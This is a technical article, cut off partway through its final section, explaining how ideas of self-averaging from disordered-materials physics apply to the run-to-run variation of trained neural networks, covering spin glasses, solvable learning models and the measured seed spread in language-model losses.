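# Self-averaging quantities and seed-specific behaviors in trained neural networks

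## What self-averaging means for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. Training involves random choices, and if engineers train the same network twice on the same data with different random choices, the individual weights of the two resulting networks have little in common. Some measurements of the two networks still agree almost exactly, especially the average error on new examples. Others may not, such as whether the network has learned a particular skill. Physicists found the same division decades ago in materials with impurities. They call a quantity self-averaging if its value in one large sample matches its average over all samples.

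### Runs and their randomness

A run is one complete training of a network, from random starting weights to final weights. The training program draws each starting weight from a fixed distribution, commonly a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the number of inputs to the layer. It then shuffles the training examples and takes them in small batches. For each batch, it computes the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. For a language model, the loss is the mean negative log probability of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Some recipes add other random steps, such as cropping or flipping training images. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so the same seed should give the same run. The ensemble of runs is the set of all models that one recipe could produce under different seeds.

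In practice the same seed often gives a different run, because the hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of additions in parallel, and the order in which they finish affects rounding. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured an effect of 0.003% of the output in a test of one operation. Engineers can switch off this randomness, but doing so reduces speed by about 15%. Even such a small effect is enough to make two runs diverge. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), which fixed every other random choice, runs on an ordinary processor were identical, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of their predictions.

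The variances from separate sources of randomness therefore do not add up to the total variance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) varied starting weights, data order and image augmentation separately and together. After a single pass through the data, varying all three gave a standard deviation of 1.33% in test accuracy between runs. Any one alone gave 60 to 75% of the full variance, so the three shares sum to well over 100%. After 64 passes, across 4,000 runs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158%, against 0.160% for varying everything. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a language model with 300 million parameters (weights). The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.0076 with only the starting weights varying, 0.0072 with only the data order varying and 0.0082 with both, though five runs per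 setting are too few to rank the three. Once any source of randomness has made two runs diverge, adding more changes little. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reviews work concluding that engineers must control nondeterminism at every level of hardware and software, because they gain nothing by controlling it at only one.

### Pretraining, post-training and sampling seeds

Training a language model involves several random procedures in sequence, and "seed" may refer to any of them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the pretraining seed fixes the starting weights and the order of that text. Post-training, or fine-tuning, continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset, for example to turn the model into an assistant, and its seed determines less. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the post-training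 seed set only the order of the data and the starting values of a small add-on matrix, but scores still varied between runs of the same recipe by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote for a benchmark result.

A sampling seed takes effect after training and does not change the weights. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, a program draws one at random, and the seed fixes the draws. A thousand answers drawn from one model therefore show how that model's answers vary, but give no information about what another training run would have produced. Experimenters often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, to keep sampling noise out of comparisons between training runs.

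The pretraining seed can affect how well a fine-tuned model generalizes much more than the fine-tuning seed does. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and attributed 89.9% of the variance in generalization to the pretraining seed. Those seven ranged from very good to bad, which probably inflates the share. A second design, with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds each, gave 73.6%. The study also split ten pretraining seeds into their starting weights and data orders and trained all 100 combinations. In this setting, a good seed depended on the particular combination of the two. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did under other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other starting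 weights (0.02).

### Relative variance and the argument from blocks

Take a magnetic crystal in which a fifth of the atomic sites, at random, hold no magnetic atom. The gaps freeze in place when the crystal forms, and physicists call this kind of randomness quenched disorder. Two crystals from the same recipe have their gaps in different places, so strictly speaking every property differs from crystal to crystal. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, call this prospect a disaster, because it would leave physicists with a theory of one specific piece of material. For most properties of large crystals the difference does not matter, and the relative variance makes that exact. For a quantity X in samples of size N (the number of atoms, say),

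R = Var(X) / mean(X)²

where the variance and the mean both run over samples. X is self-averaging if R goes to zero as N grows. The square root of R is the typical deviation of one sample as a fraction of the mean, so R = 0.0001 corresponds to a spread of about 1%. Concentration is the general name for this narrowing of a distribution around its mean. It has a practical use that Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, spell out: theorists compute averages over all possible samples, experimenters have one large sample on the bench, and self-averaging is what entitles them to compare the two.

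Why should R shrink at all? Wiseman and Domany credit the standard argument to the physicist Robert Brout. Cut the crystal into n blocks, each much larger than the correlation length, which is the distance over which one part of the material influences another. Let X be a density, such as energy per atom, so that its value for the crystal is the average of its values in the blocks. If the blocks are independent, each with mean μ and variance σ², then X has mean μ and variance σ²/n, and

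R = σ² / (nμ²).

The number of blocks grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so R falls as 1/N. A crystal with a hundred times as many atoms has a tenth of the relative spread. Neighboring blocks interact where they touch, but the surfaces' share of the whole shrinks toward zero as the blocks grow.

The argument assumes that σ² is finite and that the blocks are independent, and independence is the more delicate assumption. If every pair of blocks has correlation ρ, the variance of X is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². As n grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches ρσ². Physicists call X weakly self-averaging in intermediate cases, where R falls as a power of N but more slowly than 1/N.

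### Where self-averaging fails

A magnet loses its magnetism when heated to a certain temperature, its critical point. As it approaches that temperature, the correlation length grows until it spans the entire sample. A crystal of any size then amounts to only one block or a few, too few for Brout's averaging argument to apply. Wiseman and Domany simulated a two-dimensional magnet with randomly strong and weak bonds. Far from the critical point, the variance of every quantity they measured fell as 1/N. At the critical point, in the same samples and at the same temperature, the energy still self-averaged weakly, but the relative variance of the magnetization did not go to zero.

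Wiseman and Domany's theory of this result was partly wrong. They had expected R to decline slowly with size at the critical point, but Aharony and Harris (1996), in *Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points*, calculated that it tends to a fixed nonzero value there whenever the disorder alters the critical behavior of the pure material. Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*, then tested both predictions on a three-dimensional magnet with a fifth of its sites empty, using thousands of random samples at most sizes, and found that R does tend to a constant. They also found the mechanism. Each sample has its own transition temperature. These temperatures become more similar as samples get larger, but the transition sharpens at the same rate, so at any fixed temperature near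 the critical point some samples are above their own transition and some below. R can even increase with size. *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025) gives an example in which the relative variance of the magnetization grows steadily with N near the transition.

Self-averaging fails in a different way in spin glasses, and over a whole range of temperatures. A spin is a tiny magnet. In a spin glass, random couplings favor alignment between some pairs of spins and opposition between others, so that no arrangement satisfies every pair. In the infinite-range version of the model, every spin is coupled to every other. At low temperature this system has many possible states, with very different spins but almost equal free energy (roughly, energy with an allowance for disorder). The overlap of two states measures how alike they are, as the average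 over spins of the product of their mean orientations. Mézard, Parisi and colleagues (1984), in *Replica symmetry breaking and the nature of the spin glass phase*, calculated the distribution of overlaps between pairs of states in a given sample, and found that it depends on that sample's couplings however large N is. Intuitively, only a handful of the many states carry appreciable weight, and a different sample has a different handful (*Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses*). The average over samples can therefore be a poor guide to a single sample. In one case that Mézard and colleagues worked out, the probability that two states overlap by more than a given amount was 0.7 on average over samples, but its most likely value in a single sample was 1.

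The free energy of the same model self-averages. *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses* adds that the quantities an experimenter can measure also self-average, and that the overlap distribution is not one of these measurable quantities.

The 1984 calculation used a non-rigorous method, but *Some Exact Results on the Ultrametric Overlap Distribution* describes a later proof by Pastur and Shcherbina that supports the same conclusion. If a certain measure of the model's order did self-average, the model would have negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible. This failure of self-averaging may not extend far beyond this model. *Non-Mean-Field Behavior of Realistic Spin Glasses* rules it out for spin glasses with short-range couplings, the kind found in real materials. A standard network layer, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, resembles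 the infinite-range model more than a crystal, but the resemblance alone doesn't show whether a trained network's quantities self-average.

### From materials to training runs

The vocabulary carries over to networks as follows.

| In a disordered material | In training |
|---|---|
| One sample | One run and the model it produces |
| Quenched disorder, such as the positions of impurities | The random choices of the run: starting weights, data order, hardware effects |
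| All the samples a recipe could give | The ensemble of runs |
| Number of atoms, N | Width of the layers, number of parameters or amount of training data |
| A measured quantity, such as magnetization | Loss, a benchmark score, the share of prompts a model refuses |

The match is closest before training. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, study a network of N model neurons whose random connection strengths stay fixed in time, which is exactly what physicists mean by quenched disorder. Each neuron receives the sum of N small random contributions. In a large network, the statistics of that sum barely change from one draw of the connections to another, so an average over the neurons of one network comes close to an average over many networks. This is Brout's argument with neurons in place of blocks. Training weakens the argument because the weights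 adjust together to lower a shared loss and are no longer independent. Showing that a quantity of a trained network concentrates therefore requires a separate argument, which mathematicians have for the loss of some very wide networks.

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) applies the relative variance directly to trained layers. It proposes that layers learn best at the boundary where a certain average over their weight correlations is about to stop self-averaging, and that the network overfits beyond it. The idea is speculative and draws on critical points, where the number of independent regions stays small however large the system is. The paper's main experiment trains a small network on handwritten digits well past its best performance, which provides evidence about overfitting but does not measure how R changes with size.

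The correspondence is loose enough to cause mistakes in two places, the first of which is the disorder. A magnet in thermal equilibrium keeps no trace of its history except its fixed impurities. A training run is not in equilibrium, because engineers stop it after a set number of steps. Its starting weights also differ from impurities, because training changes the weights, and enough training might erase the influence of their initial values. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) studies this erasure in small image classifiers, and it cites work in which language models kept recognizable traces of their training seed, so the erasure is at best partial. The training set could also count as disorder, since it is one random draw from all the data that someone could have collected. Runs that differ only in their seeds share the same training set, so a relative variance across seeds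 leaves out its effect.

The notion of size also transfers only loosely to networks. A crystal's size is a single number, N, and a larger crystal just has more of the same material. A network has width, depth and a parameter count, and its training has a number of examples and a number of steps. R might fall as layers widen on a fixed dataset but behave differently when data and parameters grow together, as they do in practice. A larger network trained on more data can also gain new abilities, so the mean of X shifts along with its variance. Near the size at which an ability first appears, some runs may have it and others may not, just as magnets near the critical point can be on either side of their own transitions. Castellani and Cavagna use such a two-cluster distribution as a simple example of a quantity that does not self-average, because its mean describes neither cluster.

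### A property of quantities, and of trends

Self-averaging is therefore a property of individual quantities rather than of a network as a whole, and even taking a logarithm can change whether a quantity has it. Castellani and Cavagna point out that the free energy of a spin glass, which is proportional to the logarithm of a sum over all its states, self-averages, while the sum in general does not. Similarly, two training runs may produce models with nearly equal mean log probability per token. But the probability each model gives to a long document is the exponential of that mean times the number of tokens, so a small difference in the mean can make the two probabilities differ by a very large factor.

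In language models, too, some quantities vary much more across seeds than others. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters had fairly stable perplexity (the exponential of the loss) across pretraining seeds, but their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three pretraining seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters, which gives an R of about 0.00002. The same three models were 1.6 points apart on a grammar test.

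Self-averaging is defined by how R changes as size increases, so an R of 0.00002 at one size does not prove it. In 1998, Wiseman and Domany found that measuring each magnet at its own transition temperature instead of a common one made the distribution of results about 70 times narrower, but its width still leveled off at a constant as size increased. To show that a quantity of trained networks self-averages, an experimenter would have to estimate R at several sizes and check that it keeps falling. This takes many runs. For a normally distributed quantity, a variance estimated from n runs has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 100% for three runs and 47% for ten. Wiseman and Domany had 1,479 samples at their largest size.

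A property is seed-specific if it differs between runs of the same recipe by an amount that matters. That judgment depends on the size of the models and how they are used, so it can't be made from self-averaging alone. A model's refusal rate might self-average so slowly that two runs at today's largest scale still differ in ways their users would notice. Another quantity might never meet the physicist's definition of self-averaging because its spread levels off at one part in a thousand, but a spread that small might not matter to anyone.

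## Why the loss of a large network concentrates

Two explanations apply to the loss of a trained network, though Brout's argument does not carry over directly because the weights are no longer independent. In the high-dimensional explanation, the loss depends on the weights only through a few averages over a very large number of terms, and those averages barely vary between runs. In the other, the loss is a sum over many abilities that the network learns more or less separately, so learning some unusually well offsets learning others unusually badly. Under either explanation, two runs can have nearly equal losses and still differ a great deal in other respects.

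### A student and a teacher

Physicists first worked out the high-dimensional explanation for the perceptron, one of the simplest networks. A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, review a standard test of how well a perceptron learns. A teacher perceptron with fixed weights labels P random inputs, and a student perceptron adjusts its weights to match those labels. The generalization error is the probability that the two disagree on a new random input.

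The N weights of a perceptron form an arrow in N-dimensional space. The perceptron outputs +1 for inputs on one side of the plane perpendicular to that arrow and −1 for inputs on the other side. Student and teacher disagree only about inputs that lie between their two planes, so the generalization error is θ/π, where θ is the angle between their arrows. This angle depends on the weights only through their overlaps, which are the sum of the products of matching student and teacher weights and each perceptron's sum of squared weights.

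The simplest learning rule, due to the psychologist Donald Hebb, adds each training input to the student's weights after multiplying it by its label. Each example pushes the student's arrow slightly toward the teacher's. These pushes add up, so the component of the student's arrow along the teacher's grows in proportion to P/N. Each example also pushes the arrow in a random direction at right angles to the teacher's. Those pushes form a random walk, whose length grows only as √(P/N). The ratio of the two components gives the error:

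error = (1/π) arctan √(πN / 2P).

The error is 12% with ten examples per weight and 4% with a hundred. Neither the particular examples nor the teacher's particular weights appear in the formula.

Individual students stray less from this value as the perceptron grows, provided P/N stays fixed. A student's component along the teacher is a sum of P independent terms, so its relative variance is about 0.57/P. The squared length of the perpendicular component is a sum over N − 1 directions, so its relative variance is about 2/N. With P/N fixed, both relative variances fall as 1/N, and so the error self-averages.

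The direction of the perpendicular component does not concentrate. Two students that learn the same rule from separate sets of examples deviate from it in directions almost at right angles to each other. With ten examples per weight, each student gets 12% of new inputs wrong, but the two disagree on about 17%. Each student makes only about 30% of the other's mistakes.

These differences come from the examples, since Hebb's rule involves no random choices. Students with the same examples can differ too, because many perceptrons classify a given training set perfectly. Horner and Kühn give the average error of these perceptrons as about 0.62N/P when there are many examples. The best possible classifier takes a majority vote among all of them. Its error is lower, about 0.44N/P, because the perceptrons make different mistakes.

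### A solvable model of training

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, extend this kind of analysis to a model whose loss they can follow throughout training. The target is a weighted sum of M features of the input, where feature k has variance λₖ. The student model receives only N random mixtures of these features, and gradient descent adjusts one weight per mixture to reduce the squared error on P examples. N therefore represents the size of the model. The random mixtures correspond to a network's starting weights, so the training seed determines the mixtures.

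The student's mixtures and weights together give it an effective weight on each original feature. Let vₖ be the gap between the target's weight on feature k and the student's effective weight. Apart from any noise in the labels, the test loss is

L = (1/M) Σ λₖ vₖ².

During training, every gap influences every other because the features share mixtures and examples. Bordelon and colleagues handle this interdependence with dynamical mean-field theory, which Helias and Dahmen trace to work on spin glasses by Sompolinsky and Zippelius. The theory replaces the full system with a single component in a fluctuating environment, whose statistics must be consistent with the component's behavior.

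One way to derive this is to add a single feature to a system that already has many. The existing features exert many small, unrelated pushes on the new feature's gap. The sum of these pushes is normally distributed, and its typical size doesn't depend on the size of the system. The new gap also disturbs the existing gaps, and their response feeds back on it. This feedback is also a sum, but its variance shrinks as 1/M, so in a large system it is nearly the same in every run. Each gap therefore has a predictable part that all runs share and a random part that differs between runs.

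An appendix to the paper lists what concentrates in the limit and what does not, in terms that amount to the following.

| Same in every large run | Different from run to run |
|---|---|
| Training loss and test loss, at every point in training | The individual gaps vₖ |
| Correlation functions, such as the average over all gaps of a gap's value at one time multiplied by its value at another | The random pushes on each gap |
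| Response functions, which give the average effect of a small disturbance at one time on the system at a later time | The model's output on a given input |

### How the loss can be fixed while the function is not

The two columns of the table are compatible because the loss adds up squares, while an output adds up terms that can be positive or negative. We can write each gap as vₖ = mₖ + sₖgₖ, where mₖ and sₖ are the same in every run and gₖ is a standard normal number drawn anew for each run. In any run, some squared gaps are larger than expected and others smaller, but over M features these deviations nearly cancel, so the loss is close to the average of λₖ(mₖ² + sₖ²).

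The error on a particular input x is

(1/√M) Σ vₖ ψₖ(x),

where ψₖ(x) is the value of feature k for that input. A sum of M terms with random signs has a typical size proportional to √M, which exactly offsets the factor in front, so the random part of the error survives however large M is. For example, let there be 10,000 features of variance 1, and let every gap be purely random with variance 1. The loss is then 1 in every run, give or take 1.4%. The error on any typical input is a normally distributed number with standard deviation 1, and another run draws a different one. Like the two perceptron students, the runs lie at the same distance from the target but in different directions.

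Averaging the outputs of several runs removes some of this error. If E students with separate seeds have independent random parts, averaging leaves each mₖ unchanged and divides the variance of the random part by E. The loss of the averaged model is

L(E) = B + V/E,

where B, the bias, comes from the predictable parts and V, the variance, from the random parts. Averaging two students lowers the loss by V/2. Their outputs differ by 2V in mean square, so the improvement is a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. For squared error this relation holds for any two models, whatever their architecture. If two runs with equal losses had learned the same function, averaging them would gain nothing. The loss of a language model behaves similarly. Averaging the probabilities that several models give to the next token never yields a higher loss than the models have on average, and it yields a lower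 one wherever they disagree about the correct token.

In practice, runs usually share a training set, and part of each student's random error comes from that set. Bordelon and colleagues separate this part from the part due to the seed. Averaging over seeds removes only the seed's part, and removing the dataset's part would require averaging over models trained on different datasets. Even then the bias remains, because it depends on N and P. A larger model has lower bias as well as lower variance, so training one large model is usually better than averaging several small ones with the same total compute.

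### Two different limits

The results above hold when M, N and P all go to infinity in fixed proportion. Infinitely wide networks trained on a fixed dataset, which theorists also study, behave differently. In the solvable model, as N grows with everything else fixed, the random mixtures become so numerous that together they are equivalent to the original features. The seed then stops mattering, and the output on each input concentrates along with the loss. Near this limit, a finite network's output is the infinite network's output plus noise, and averaging over enough finite networks removes the noise.

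Bordelon and colleagues show both behaviors in a version of the model where all features have equal variance. When the student has more parameters than examples, the average of infinitely many students performs as well as an infinitely large student. When the student has fewer parameters than examples, the average performs worse, because limited size biases every student in the same way.

Whether runs converge on the same function or only on the same loss thus depends on how the data grows relative to the network. Engineers scaling up language models increase both, which is closer to the fixed-proportion limit, where runs agree on the loss but not on individual outputs. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the solvable model leaves out much of what happens in real training.

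### Where real training departs from the model

Bordelon and colleagues find that, for finite networks, the variance of the loss across draws of the mixtures and data falls as 1/P + 1/N. The constants depend on the task, so this rate alone does not determine how large the variance is.

Long training makes the infinite limit a worse approximation. Early in training, the difference in loss between a student of size N and an infinitely large one shrinks as 1/N, whatever the task. Later, the rate depends on the task, and in the paper's main simulations it is only about 1/√N. Making a student four times as large therefore removes three quarters of the difference early in training but only half of it late. These figures describe the average loss, not its spread between runs, but they show that a network can start close to its infinite limit and move away from it. In the solvable model, the limits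 of long training and large size can be taken in either order with the same result. This may not hold for networks whose features change as they learn.

Real data also have structure that the model lacks. The derivation treats the features and mixtures as independent random numbers, which need not be normally distributed as long as their sums obey the central limit theorem. In a real network, the architecture determines how a finite set of features relates to the infinite one, and Bordelon and colleagues note that the form of this relation is generally unknown. The sentences of a document also depend on one another, so a text corpus contains far fewer independent examples than tokens.

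The solvable model's most serious omission is feature learning. The paper tests the model's predictions, which assume fixed features, against image classifiers of several widths trained with different seeds. The predictions matched linearized versions of these networks, but the actual networks improved faster with compute, and their features changed substantially throughout training. In the model, every student receives its mixtures at the start, so none can discover a feature that another misses. The model also has a simple loss surface, whereas gradient descent in a layered network can settle in a poor local minimum, as Horner and Kühn point out. The model can therefore explain why loss concentrates around one value, but not why some runs acquire an ability that others do not.

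### A sum over many abilities

The explanation from many abilities starts with this kind of all-or-nothing learning. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and acquiring it lowers the loss on the tokens it helps predict. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger networks learn more quanta. If the frequencies follow a power law, the loss also follows a power law in network size, so a smooth scaling law can be the sum of many sudden steps.

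The model assumes a fixed order of learning and so does not directly address seeds. Adding chance to it is simple. Suppose that there are K abilities of equal weight, that a run learns each one with probability q, and that any two abilities have correlation r across runs. The share of abilities that a run learns has mean q and variance q(1 − q)(1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Dividing by q² gives the relative variance:

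R = ((1 − q) / (qK)) × (1 + (K − 1)r).

This is the earlier formula for correlated blocks, with abilities in place of blocks. If q = 0.5 and the K = 10,000 abilities are independent, R is 0.0001 and the relative spread is 1%. Each run learns about 5,000 abilities, but has only an even chance of learning any particular one. Two runs have only about 2,500 learned abilities in common, and they differ on about 5,000 of the 10,000. The relative spread in loss would be even smaller than 1%, because part of any language model's loss comes from the unpredictability of text and is the same in every run.

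Even a weak correlation of r = 0.01 raises the relative spread from 1% to about 10%. The 10,000 abilities then vary as much as 99 independent ones would, and adding more abilities hardly reduces the spread, because R approaches r(1 − q)/q instead of zero. Such a correlation might arise if an unstable period in training set back many abilities at once, or if many abilities depended on a common prerequisite.

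Correlations can also be negative, for instance when abilities compete for limited capacity. When r is at its minimum, −1/(K − 1), every run learns the same number of abilities, so all runs have the same loss even though the abilities they learn differ. A small spread in loss is therefore evidence against strong positive correlations, but not evidence that two runs learned the same abilities.

### Unequal weights

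Some abilities affect the loss much more than others. Give ability i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the abilities be independent. Then

R = ((1 − q) / q) × Σ wᵢ²,

so 1/Σwᵢ² acts as the effective number of abilities. If one ability has 10% of the total weight and the other 9,999 share the rest equally, the effective number is about 99, and the relative spread is again 10%. The distribution now has a different shape, however. Runs that learned the heavy ability cluster around a weighted share of 0.55 and the others around 0.45, so a single ability has made the total bimodal.

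Power-law weights could be a bigger obstacle to self-averaging. Suppose the ability of rank k has a weight proportional to 1/k^1.1. Even with infinitely many abilities, the effective number of abilities is only about 75, because the first few carry so much of the weight. If each ability were a coin toss, the loss would not self-average.

The order of learning in the quantization model prevents this, because every run learns the most common abilities. Chance mainly affects abilities near the limit of what a network of a given size can learn. With the same weights, suppose that every run learns the first 500 abilities, no run learns any beyond rank 2,000, and each run has an independent 50% chance of learning each of the roughly 1,500 in between. Two runs then differ on about 750 abilities. Yet the part of the loss due to missing abilities has a relative spread of only about 0.2%, because most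 of that loss comes from the rarer abilities that no run learned. If the uncertain range moves up in proportion as networks grow, R falls as one over the number of abilities learned. A correlation of 0.01 among the uncertain abilities would raise the spread to about 0.7% and keep it from falling much further as networks grow.

Loss can therefore self-average even if the number of abilities that depend on chance increases with network size. This requires that none of these abilities has a large weight in the loss and that few of them succeed or fail together. Both conditions are plausible for a loss averaged over a large amount of varied text, but less so for a narrow test, where one or two abilities may determine most of the score.

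### Martin's proposal about the boundary

If these explanations are right, larger networks should generally be further from any failure of self-averaging. But in November 2026 Martin proposed that the best-trained layers are right at the boundary where self-averaging fails. Martin takes a layer's weight matrix W, which has N rows, and calculates the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N. These measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions in its input. In many well-trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues falls off as a power law, proportional to λ^−α, with α often close to 2.

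When the exponent is 2, the eigenvalues between 1 and 2 contribute as much to the average eigenvalue as those between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. With a larger exponent, each successive range contributes less, and the average depends on many eigenvalues. With a smaller exponent, each range contributes more than the one before, and a few of the largest eigenvalues dominate the average. This is the same problem of unequal weights as before, and Martin's notation includes the same formula for the effective number of contributors. Martin interprets an exponent near 2 as a sign that a layer has learned as much structure as it can before a few directions dominate and the network overfits.

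The broadest support for this comes from surveys of hundreds of trained models, which fitted the exponents with a tool Martin developed. The paper's own experiments mostly use small networks that classify handwritten digits, and their results are mixed. In five runs at the highest of six learning rates, the first layer's exponent averaged 2.004. But successive bands of eigenvalues, which should have contributed equally, contributed 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times their mean.

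Comparisons of training algorithms also fit the proposal poorly. Under AdamW, a standard algorithm, the first layer's exponent quickly fell below 2 and stayed there while accuracy continued to rise. Under Muon, a newer algorithm, two layers stayed near 4 for the first twenty passes through the data, although the network was already accurate. When Martin added a correction to AdamW that moved the exponents toward 2, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. In preliminary experiments, however, the same method restored the accuracy of a badly overfitted network, which suggests that the exponent may be more useful for detecting or repairing overfitting than for improving ordinary training.

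Martin acknowledges that the paper does not prove that training algorithms lead to this boundary, or that the pattern holds for all architectures and datasets. The spectrum of one layer also does not establish how much runs differ. A few eigenvalues could dominate a layer and still have nearly the same values in every run, so their average would vary little across seeds. Even if the average did vary, the loss might not, just as the energy of Wiseman and Domany's magnets self-averaged when their magnetization did not.

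## How much language models differ across seeds at nearly equal loss

Two pretraining runs of the same language-model recipe usually end with losses that differ by a few thousandths to about a hundredth, and their loss curves have almost the same shape. The two models still give different answers to many multiple-choice questions, and their next-token probabilities differ most for rare words. These differences largely cancel in the average on test data that resemble the training data, but often not on other kinds of data.

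### The spread in loss

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a model with 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens under five pretraining seeds. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027, nearly all of it due to the seeds rather than the limited size of the validation set. Because loss is a mean negative log probability, a difference of 0.0027 means one model typically gives the correct token a probability about 0.3% higher than the other.

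Other recipes give figures of a similar size. The standard deviation was 0.0082 for the model with 300 million parameters in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, and *SPICE* (2026) cites another group's figure of at most 0.011 for four seeds of a model with 134 million. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found less variation in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on three separate samples of a billion tokens, with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 at a loss of about 3. The training text also differed between these runs, so these figures should, if anything, overstate the effect of the seed. The largest of them, 0.0032, corresponds to a relative variance R of about 0.000001.

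These recipes differ in data, training length and batch size, so comparing them does not show how the spread changes with model size. Batch size alone may have a large effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the standard deviation was 15 times as large for the largest batches as for the smallest, though three runs per setting give only a rough estimate.

Loss varies so little across seeds that a few runs can be enough to compare methods whose losses are close. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three pretraining seeds per configuration. For one variant of its training method, this was enough to rule out an improvement in loss of more than 0.0046 at 360 million parameters, 0.0023 at 1.3 billion and 0.0025 at 3.1 billion.

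### Loss curves that agree more closely than repeated runs

The shape of the loss curve repeats even more precisely than the final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token in small images or records of chess games. The models had about 10 to 80 million parameters, and each received the compute-optimal amount of data, the amount that gives the lowest loss for the compute spent.

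Larger models train for longer and reach lower losses, so their raw curves do not line up. To compare them, Qiu and colleagues fitted a scaling law and used it to estimate L₀, the irreducible loss that would remain however large the model became. They then calculated a normalized loss curve for each run:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀),

where L(x) is the run's loss after a fraction x of its training. Every normalized curve ends at exactly 1. Two measures describe how much the curves vary:

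Δ(x) = standard deviation of ℓ(x) across sizes and seeds / mean of ℓ(x)

σ(x) = standard deviation of L(x) − L₀ across seeds at one size / mean of L(x) − L₀

Δ is the deviation across model sizes, and σ is the noise floor across seeds. The square of σ is the relative variance R of the reducible loss, L − L₀.

With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), Δ was about as large as σ, so after normalization, models of different sizes differed about as much as repeated runs of one model. When the learning rate decayed to zero, as in many practical recipes, Δ fell below σ for up to the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

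The average curves collapse because of how scaling laws combine data and model size. With a constant learning rate, the reducible loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is roughly t^−μ + p^−ν, leaving out constant factors. Compute is proportional to t × p, and the best way to divide a compute budget keeps the first term at r = ν/μ times the second. The normalized curve then becomes

ℓ(x) = (r x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1),

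which no longer depends on p. Learning-rate decay changes the shape of the curve, but in nearly the same way at every size.

Supercollapse concerns the noise around these averages, and it results from dividing each run's loss curve by its final loss. Suppose a run's reducible loss is the average over seeds multiplied by 1 + ψ(x), so that ψ(x) is its fractional deviation at that point. The noise floor σ is the typical size of ψ(x). The final loss has its own deviation, ψ(1), so the normalized curve deviates by about ψ(x) − ψ(1). A run that is 1% above average late in training will probably finish close to 1% above average, so most of the deviation cancels. If the two deviations are equally large and have correlation c, normalizing multiplies the variance by 2(1 − c). This reduces the noise whenever c is above 0.5, and at c = 0.95 it removes about two thirds of the standard deviation.

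Learning-rate decay increases this correlation. Each training step adds noise in proportion to the learning rate, so once the rate is low, little new noise can separate ψ(x) from ψ(1). Qiu and colleagues derived a formula in which Δ shrinks with the square root of the learning rate, and the formula fit their measurements under several schedules. If they had divided by the average final loss instead of each run's own final loss, Δ would have been about equal to σ and supercollapse would have disappeared.

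Supercollapse therefore does not make final losses less noisy. Later in training, the seed mostly scales a run's whole loss curve by a constant factor. An engineer who knew the curve's common shape from small models could predict a large run's final loss from its loss at 80% of training, with an error smaller than the usual difference between seeds.

The collapse also occurs in more realistic training recipes. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), by researchers at the chip company Cerebras, found it in Celerity, a family of language models in which width, depth, batch size and other settings all change with scale. Curves from the Llama 2 family do not collapse, because those models trained on different amounts of data per parameter. In *ABRA* (2026), Chickering, Lin and colleagues replicated the collapse in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained models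 with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, using four seeds for each size, and Δ was at or below σ after the first 15% of training. They kept the learning rate constant, so the experiment did not test the tighter agreement that learning-rate decay produces.

### Stable scores and two unstable runs

Benchmark scores are also fairly stable in PolyPythias, a public collection of 50 language-model pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each size to add to an existing one. Every run took 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text with about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights, the order of the documents and how the program packed them into training sequences.

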